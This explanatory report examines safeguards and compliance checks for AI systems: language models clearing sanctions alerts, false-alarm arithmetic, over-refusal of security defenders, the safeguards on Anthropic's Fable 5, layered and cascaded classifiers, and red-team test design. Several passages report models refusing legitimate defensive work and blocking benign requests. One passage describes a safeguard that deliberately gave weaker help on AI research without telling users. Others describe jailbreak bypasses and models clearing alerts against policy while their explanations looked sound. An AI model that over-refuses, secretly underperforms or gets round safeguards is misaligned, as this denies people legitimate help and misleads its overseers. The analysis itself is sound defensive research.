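The best argument for automated clearing is the time it saves. In Huyut's test, Gemma reduced the number of innocent customers sent to level 2 from 1,653 to seven, and a typical answer took about one to nine seconds, depending on the model. But much of this saving doesn't require a language model, since the date rule alone removed 82% of the innocent customers.

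Language models can also use descriptions that a string measure ignores. *How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes two records of Austrian local politicians that a conventional matcher scored at 0.97. A language model correctly kept them apart because they were deputy councillors in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. But models have also had difficulty matching records of a defence minister who later became prime minister. OpenSanctions uses a second model to challenge the first one's decision and sends disagreements to a person. It uses this system to merge duplicate records, not to clear alerts at a bank, and gives no error rates.

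Consistency is a weaker argument. A bank can give a model the same policy for every alert, but the model may not follow it. DeepSeek called the dates a conflict in 18 of its 21 false clearances, contrary to the policy. Gemma judged the names to be different in 11 of its 17. Qwen assessed the record correctly in 17 of its 24 but cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its explanations in those cases would have found nothing wrong. And a model that consistently mistakes one kind of variant for a different name will miss every listed person whose name varies in that way.

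Human reviewers can ask the customer for a document or look for evidence outside the two records, and the law may require their involvement. Huyut cites an EU regulation that applies from July 2027 and requires "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer. But there is little evidence on how accurate reviewers are. The Bank of Scotland case shows that a reviewer can wrongly clear a sanctioned customer, but one case doesn't give an error rate. Smith and colleagues used analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so their test can't reveal the analysts' own mistakes. Huyut compared the models with simple rules, not with people, so a false-clearance rate of about 2% could be better or worse than that of the staff a model would replace.

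Huyut recommends having an ordinary program compare the dates, a model judge only the names, and staff review a sample of the clearances, since a wrong clearance could let a listed person through. A second program could reject any clearance that contradicts the model's assessment. If the models' judgements of names stayed the same, these two programs would leave about three false clearances by DeepSeek, one by Qwen and 11 by Gemma among the 1,097 listed people. Nobody has tested this combination, and the estimate comes from the data that suggested it. The bank could try the combination on past alerts while its analysts continue to make the real decisions. It could also add invented customers with variant spellings of listed names, so that it knows in advance which alerts nobody should clear.

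## What provokes false alarms, and what do they cost?

Like sanctions screening, any check that looks for something rare can raise mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them break a rule, a base rate of 0.1%. A check with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate stops 950 of the violations. It also stops 1% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, or 9,990. Only 950 of its 10,940 alerts are correct, so its precision is 8.7%. The general formula is:

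precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| Recall falls to 80% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Violations rise to 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
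| Violations fall to 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Perfect recall barely helps, because it adds only 50 correct alerts to about 11,000. The share of alerts that are correct depends mainly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the base rate. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

The bank's compliance check had 94% precision on 200 draft replies, half of which contained investment advice. If only one reply in 1,000 contained advice, its precision would fall to 1.6%, even with the same recall (80%) and false-alarm rate (5%). A test with 100 acceptable replies is too small to show whether a check is good enough for live use. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 37% chance of flagging none of the 100, which would make its false-alarm rate appear to be zero.

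Anthropic runs a monitor with error rates of this order. After each reply, its model Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation may involve harmful activity. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the company reports a 1% false-positive rate on Claude Fable 5. It also reports that the monitor finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the monitor's flags would be correct. Its true recall may be below 78%, because that figure leaves out harmful conversations that both systems miss.

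Such a monitor can still be useful, because it only marks conversations for later investigation. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If bank staff spend five minutes on each of the 10,940 alerts, the work takes about 912 hours, including 833 on harmless requests. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss correct alerts. If the check blocks requests automatically, the bank saves the staff time, but 9,990 harmless requests go unanswered. Over-redaction does a different kind of harm, because it removes words that the assistant needs.

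To reduce false alarms, the bank has to know what causes them. A check may flag text for harmless words that often appear in violations, in which case it needs better training or more context. The operator may have set a low threshold, and can raise it. Or somebody may have tampered with the text to get it blocked, which is a security problem.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

People who protect computer systems have to ask about malware and break-ins, so their questions share many words with an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often language models refuse to help these defenders. It used 2,390 single exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems while professionals attack them with the organisers' permission.

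The study measured refusals by three models from 2024, whose developers had trained them to decline dangerous requests. The models themselves did the refusing, so the figures are not error rates for a separate check. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for help making a system more secure (43.8%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs.

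The researchers also searched the requests for 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of the requests with such a term and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The requests with attack terms may have asked for riskier things, since the two groups contain different requests, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. One of the paper's examples of a wrongly refused request is for a password-guessing tool to train competitors, and refusing it might be reasonable under a cautious policy.

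The 11 terms also explain few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the terms, and that those requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features of a request predict a refusal, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Attack terms and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while an embedding of the whole request scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests. If so, deleting a few words from a blocklist would not help much.

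The refusal rates are probably too high, because a program counted refusals by searching for set phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The researchers call the sample random, but the program counted only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so it is hard to use the sample to correct the overall rate. The program also counted any reply containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware, so it may have exaggerated the effect of attack terms too. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website, calls the whole 12.2% outright refusals, but the paper's figure also includes softer refusals and vague answers.

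The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Models may well have learned to distrust such claims, since attackers make them too. But some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model sometimes answers a request it has previously refused, and the paper does not report a rerun of the unchanged requests. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, seems to be based on about ten requests.

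### When someone wants the service blocked

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) showed that attackers who can tamper with a user's prompts or a model's training can make safeguards reject most harmless requests.

The most direct defence is to control who can change the text that an application adds to users' messages, the documents it retrieves and its training data. The bank can also compare the live versions with approved copies. Other software can screen requests for improbable wording, as with texts written to mislead an LLM judge, or run the check on several slightly altered copies of each request, since small changes often stop manipulated text from working. Researchers designed both of these methods to counter text that is meant to slip past a check, so these methods may work less well against induced false alarms.

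The bank should also track what share of requests its checks stop. Starling did not keep these figures, which would show when a check never fires or suddenly fires all the time. If the share jumps, staff can send a few ordinary requests through the live system and then send the same requests directly to the check. If the live system blocks them but the check approves them, something in between may be adding text that triggers the check. Staff should not switch the check off as a quick fix, because that may be what the attacker wants.

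### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners, and Fable 5, which had extra classifiers, went to the general public. The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually still got an answer, but a weaker one.

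*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The threshold for blocking is low, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. It can include debugging, secure coding and log analysis, all of which Anthropic classes as benign. The company also blocks a large fraction of what it calls low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

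Anthropic at first redirected most biology and chemistry requests, including everyday questions about health. These redirections resulted from a broad rule as well as a low threshold. A classifier that redirected a question about a blood test was working as designed, although Anthropic counts such cases as false positives.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is hard to compare with a false-alarm rate because it includes correct alerts and because a session can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and alerts occurred independently, an alert on 0.26% of requests would be enough to affect 5% of sessions. The rate could also differ greatly between users. If one session in 25 were about security, and the safeguards triggered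 in all of those sessions and no others, the average would be only 4%.

Security specialists soon complained about false alarms. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche said the model treated a request to write secure code as security work and passed it to the weaker model. He thought the safeguards were based on keywords. Anthropic describes them as trained classifiers, but a classifier with a low threshold could look much the same to a user. Varin Khera, co-founder of a security company, told SecurityWeek that ordinary defensive terms triggered the safeguards far more often than the 5% Anthropic reported. Both could be right, since he tested security prompts and Anthropic averaged over all users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy,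 a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

### The invisible safeguards

A different safeguard caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI systems and would not tell users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

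Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would hold back others' research while using its best model for its own. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they do in cybersecurity and biology.

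In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, and that building a robust one takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

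This is a trade-off, but secrecy also makes a false-alarm rate harder to verify. Users who see a notice can report a mistake, while those who get a poor answer without one may blame the model, or may use the answer without realizing it is poor.

### The bypass and the new classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both versions of the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

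Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the blocked work was routine defence. In an open letter that CyberScoop reported, security researchers also questioned whether the findings counted as offensive capabilities, and said Fable 5's safeguards were already notoriously oversensitive.

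Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

The 99% measures recall on one known technique. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the request and doesn't change what the model can do, so a different request might still get the same result. According to Anthropic, researchers at a US government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is some outside support, but it is reported by Anthropic and doesn't include an error rate. The extra false alarms are unsurprising if the bypass involved routine defensive work, because a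 check that blocks such work will also catch programmers just looking for mistakes in their code.

Luta Security welcomed Fable 5's return in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, but objected that safeguards still flagged defensive work and passed it to weaker models.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms in several steps. In August, it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked experts to review them, and retrained the classifier with new examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should see far fewer interruptions to questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

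Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The table shows the reductions Anthropic reported. The last row multiplies them, which gives only a rough total because the company measured different things each time.

| Change | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| August: new biology classifier | – | about 85% fewer fallbacks |
| September: Fable 5.1 | about 60% fewer false positives | – |
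| November: Fable 5.2 | about 60% fewer blocks | about 40% fewer blocks |
| Combined | about 84% fewer | about 91% fewer |

According to MacRumors (2026), the September figure for cybersecurity was for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions in September, but this probably refers to the August change. The cybersecurity reduction is measured from the stricter summer system, so the fall since the June launch may be smaller than it appears in the table.

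A fall in blocks could also mean that the classifiers now miss more violations. When almost all requests are harmless, most blocks are likely to be false alarms, so most of the reduction probably benefited ordinary users. But if most blocks are false alarms, the total number of blocks is almost no guide to recall. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's own assessment that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1.

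Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that false positives in cybersecurity fell partly because of a policy change that let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. Such a change can reduce false alarms without making a classifier any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. It may be sensible, but buyers comparing two versions should ask whether the policy changed between them.

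### Was the wide margin justified?

Suppose that a false pass does harm H, a false alarm costs C, and a request has probability p of being a violation. Approving the request has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a false pass is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being a violation, even though almost all requests just above that threshold are harmless.

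This is essentially Anthropic's argument. Help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so H is enormous, and the fallback to another Claude model keeps C low. Anthropic also argues that the margin protects against minor bypasses, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. It says that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

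The researchers' objections amount to different estimates of H and C. If other models can find the same vulnerabilities, blocking Fable 5 from finding them prevents little harm. Anthropic made the same point about the Amazon report when it defended its safeguards. The company says the margin exists to catch dangerous requests that look like harmless ones, even if most of what it blocks is harmless. That is reasonable, but it depends on how many dangerous requests a narrower margin would let through, and Anthropic has not published that number.

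False alarms may also do more harm than the fallback suggests. They mostly affect defenders, who may need an answer during an attack, while attackers can use models without such safeguards. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated agent can't rephrase a request as easily as a person can, and might leave a system exposed while reporting the job as complete. They did not test this. Anthropic may also lose business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. His company stands to gain from such customers, so his account is weak evidence of how many there are.

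The June bypass supports neither side very well. If Anthropic is right, the margin worked, because the researchers got only routine results. But the margin did not stop the government from restricting the model, and all users lost access to it for more than two weeks.

The later reductions are also ambiguous. If Fable 5.2 is as robust as the earlier system with far fewer blocks, the earlier system blocked many requests for little benefit. Anthropic can reply that the better classifiers did not exist in June. That defence is stronger for biology, where the company had to write new rules and retrain, than for vulnerability finding, which it could have allowed from the start. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish recall and false-alarm rates before and after each change, at several thresholds and on the same set of requests.

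A company can also use different thresholds for different users. A request to test a network for weaknesses is much less likely to be malicious if it comes from a security firm whose identity the company has checked, so p is lower and approval makes more sense. A user's claim of authorisation is poor evidence because anyone can type it, so Campbell recommends that the system supply this information separately from the prompt. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in these fields can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

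Verification takes time, however, and can exclude legitimate users. In September, MacRumors reported that Mythos 5.1 was open only to American companies and individuals in the access programmes. Verification would be easier for the bank, because it already knows who its staff are. It could let its licensed advisers use the assistant without the advice check, and keep the strict threshold for customers.

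## Does adding more checks reduce errors?

Moving a check's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Adding a second check can improve on this trade-off, but only if the two checks make different mistakes. The result also depends on how the system combines their verdicts.

### Combining two checks

Suppose the bank has two advice checks, each of which misses 10% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable replies. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one check doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. If either check may block a reply, a violation gets through only when both miss it:

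misses = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

false alarms = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

If both checks must agree before the system blocks anything, a violation gets through when at least one check misses it:

misses = 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%

false alarms = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

The table applies these rates to 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 break the rule. It also includes a majority vote among three such checks.

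| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Violations caught | Acceptable replies stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Either of two may block | 1% | 1.99% | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 810 | 100 | 89.0% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 972 | 298 | 76.5% |
| Either of two may block, but both miss the same violations | 10% | 1.99% | 900 | 19,880 | 4.3% |

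The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check, but only because the errors are independent. In the last row, both checks miss the same replies, so the second check catches nothing new. It still doubles the false alarms, because the two checks wrongly flag different replies.

Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that receive the same text:

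share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For the bank's checks, the result is 1% + (ρ × 9%). A correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, which is less than half of one check's miss rate but more than four times the rate for independent checks.

Two checks can also share fewer errors than chance would predict. The hybrid personal-data detectors work because the recogniser finds the names that patterns always miss.

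### Why checks miss the same violations

Developers often train guard models on the same public datasets and use similar language models to write or label more examples. If those examples leave out indirect advice, every guard trained on them may miss it. Some texts are also hard for any check to classify, such as a reply that hints at a fund through a story about another saver.

Models from different companies can make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using two better checks might increase the overlap. However, those questions had several possible wrong answers, while a compliance check has only two verdicts, so two checks that are both wrong about a reply always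 agree. The bank needs to know how often both checks are wrong about the same reply.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

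effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges (k = 9) are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, so the bank could still get a wrong answer from a unanimous verdict.

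Other studies found similar overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

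These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers knew which model was best only after they had marked the answers. In Kohli's study, a Qwen model did best on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A bank that has to choose one model in advance could choose badly, and a panel would give it some protection. Kohli also took a third of the sentence pairs from those that people disagreed about most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority opinions, and the models' errors could be less correlated when they apply a clearly written rule.

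### Measuring the overlap

The bank can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same labelled violations. Suppose each misses 10 out of 100, and six of those are the same. The correlation between their misses is then 0.56, and adding the second check reduces misses from 10% to 6%. But ten misses are too few for a good estimate. The true share of the first check's misses that the second also misses could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

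A more efficient test would be to collect several hundred violations that the current check has missed and run the new check on those, since they are the only violations it can add to the number caught. The bank should also run the new check on acceptable replies that the current check passes, to count the new false alarms.

Two safeguards can be highly correlated because neither blocks anything. This happened when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open model from 2023. Two of them blocked nothing in a shared set of 800 texts, so their correlation was 1.000. Testers need to run the same texts without a safeguard to recognise such cases.

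Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that adding up separate tests gives too optimistic a picture of the whole system. They estimated the combined error rates from tests of each safeguard, then tested the assembled system:

| Error | Estimated from separate tests | Measured on the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (six safeguards) | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused (all seven) | 60% | 83% |

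The first row leaves out a guard model that did nearly all the blocking and would have hidden any effect of the other safeguards. None of the four pairs of weaker safeguards tested stopped more than the pair's stronger member did alone.

The assembled system refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, so the others process different text than they did when tested separately. These results come from small, old models and deliberately difficult requests, so the bank's rates would differ. But its checks also interact, because the personal-data detector replaces names and numbers with placeholders. The bank should test whether the advice check still works on replies that contain these placeholders.

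### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running several large checks on every request takes a lot of compute. Anthropic reduced the compute needed by arranging its checks in a cascade, in which a lightweight check selects which exchanges go to a more intensive one.

The earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. The researchers trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

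Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing.
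2. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It receives both the user's message and the reply. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this step.
3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Positive scores point towards harm and negative scores away from it. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score.

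The classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so the probe needs very high recall. Its threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table gives computing cost relative to their version of the earlier design.

| System | Computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Live queries refused |
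|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because a newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut computing by a factor of three. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

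Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass, meaning a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got answers to all eight. This is a good result, but the difference from the earlier design could partly be luck. The earlier design had 13 bypasses in 695,000 attempts, and if the final system were no better, testers would still find at most one in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

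The probe and the classifier work well together because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them learned from similar data. A check that uses different information can therefore help even if its training examples are not new. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason for caution, since one of their probes blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those that testers had adapted to it. However, their probes were simpler, and their test software could use a probe's result for every candidate request, while Anthropic's testers had only ordinary access to the protected model.

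### A refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate

The 0.05% refusal rate is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, when it ran in "shadow" mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of the flags may have been correct. If half were, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.025%. The refusal rate does not measure recall, since even a check that never ran would have a refusal rate of zero.

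But Anthropic's announcement describes the figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls it a false-positive rate, down from 0.38%.

The 0.38% is a different measure. It is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added their classifiers to a model that already refused some requests by itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase, about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

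Anthropic calculated the 87% drop it claims by dividing one of these figures by the other. The table of four systems gives a better comparison, with refusals falling from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about 32%. Even that is approximate, because the systems protected different models. The final system also refused more queries than either of the two before it, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

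### When a check gives no verdict

Each extra check adds a step that can fail to run. If a request must pass five checks, and each independently fails to run 0.1% of the time, about 5,000 requests in a million will lack at least one verdict. The system must then either continue without that verdict or stop the request.

If a system blocks only when two checks agree, and it treats a missing verdict as approval, one broken check prevents the working one from blocking anything.

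The bank can weigh the harm from continuing against the harm from stopping, as it would when setting a threshold. The failed check gave no score, so the bank can start with the base rate as its estimate of how likely a violation is. A base rate of 0.1% favors continuing for a question about opening hours. For a payment without a sanctions check, a false pass does far more harm, and stopping may do little harm because the payment can wait an hour.

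But some texts are more likely than others to make a check fail. A very long text is more likely to cause a timeout, and someone who notices this might send one on purpose. A language model may also refuse to judge a text because of its harmful content. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the model that graded replies gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003, and a second model judged 167 of those 240 to be harmful. Most of the requests in that study were harmful, so the share of unjudged replies that are harmful would be lower at a bank. Still, a missing verdict can be a reason to suspect a text.

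| Failure | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check times out | A violation may pass, perhaps because someone caused the delay | The customer waits, or loses the whole service during an outage | Retry once, then use a simpler backup check; hold payments |
| The check can't process the format, such as a scanned letter | Nothing has checked the contents | The customer has to send them another way | Reject the file and ask for typed text |
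| The check returns no readable verdict | The text may be one that the model refused to judge | A harmless reply is delayed | Retry once, then hold the reply for staff |

During a long outage, the bank could use different policies for different services. For example, it could keep answering questions from a set of approved replies while suspending payments and any discussion of investments.

A company can also override a supplier's default. If Microsoft's filter fails and lets a request through, the bank's software could look for the error message in the response and hold the reply. Some products let the operator choose how to handle errors. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, for example, describes separate error settings for requests and responses.

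An unsupported language is harder to notice than an unsupported file, because the check may still return a verdict. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, and that quality might vary in others. The bank would need to run its own language detection and decide which languages the assistant may use.

A check can also flag a violation correctly while the software around it fails to block the text. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a setting that records violations but lets them through, which is useful for testing a new check but dangerous if someone forgets to turn it off. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when a red-teamer seemed to have defeated their system. The classifier had flagged the text correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user.

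The bank can look for such faults by disabling each check in a test copy of the assistant, then sending it an unsupported file and an unreadable verdict. The bank should examine what the customer would receive in each case, because the check's log may record a correct verdict that the assistant never acted on.

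## How is a red-team test of a check designed and scored?

Switching a check off in a test copy shows what happens when it fails to run. The bank needs a separate, planned test to measure how often a working check gives the wrong verdict and how long it withstands someone who keeps trying to defeat it. This test combines a fixed set of labelled texts with a search by adaptive testers.

### The written plan

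The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recommends starting from a clear problem statement. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template for developers. For the advice check, the bank's plan might look like this:

| Item | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Permission | Four named testers may attack the test copy between 1 and 14 March, using invented customers and no live payments |
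| Rule | Taken together, the replies must not steer a customer to a product on the basis of her circumstances |
| Harm | A customer buys an unsuitable fund on the bank's advice, and the bank breaks the terms of its licence |
| Access | Testers see the assistant's replies, as a customer would, but not the check's scores |
| Budget | Ten hours for each tester and 5,000 messages in total |
| Emergency | A tester who reaches real customer data stops and phones the security team |

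The bank also needs its suppliers' permission. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of LLM judges, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

The tester's level of access greatly affects the result. Suppose the check blocks anything above 0.50. A tester who can see that a new wording lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.58 knows that she is getting closer, while one who sees only that both wordings were refused learns almost nothing. The bank could run the test with a customer's access first, then repeat it with the scores visible in case an attacker finds a way to see them.

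### Matched pairs

For each violation in the fixed set, the testers write an acceptable text that resembles it as closely as possible.

| Category | Breaks the rule | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recommendation | Tells the customer to buy the technology fund | Explains what the technology fund holds |
| Timing | Tells the customer to sell before the summer | Explains how to sell and how long it takes |
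| Personal circumstances | Names the income fund to a customer who retires soon and fears losses | Names the same fund to a customer who asked only which one is mostly bonds |
| Half-refusal | Declines to advise, then mentions what people like her usually choose | Declines to advise and gives a licensed adviser's number |

The bank can count a pair as correct only if the check blocks the violation and passes its partner. A check that blocks everything has perfect recall but no correct pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. The pairs also help locate faults. If the check gives the same verdict on both halves of the "personal circumstances" pairs, it probably isn't using the rest of the conversation.

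The texts used to test a banking chatbot have to be about banking. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) give this example in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* and warn that inputs from outside the chatbot's field can produce a misleading success rate.

The bank should keep perhaps a third of the pairs private. Engineers who see a text that the check missed can fix the check for that text alone, and only texts they have never seen would reveal this. All rewordings of a text must be either private or shared, or the engineers will in effect have seen the private ones.

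### A sample of live replies

In a bank of matched pairs, half the items are violations, and the pairs cover only the kinds of advice their writers thought of. People therefore also need to read a sample of real replies, including ones that the check approved.

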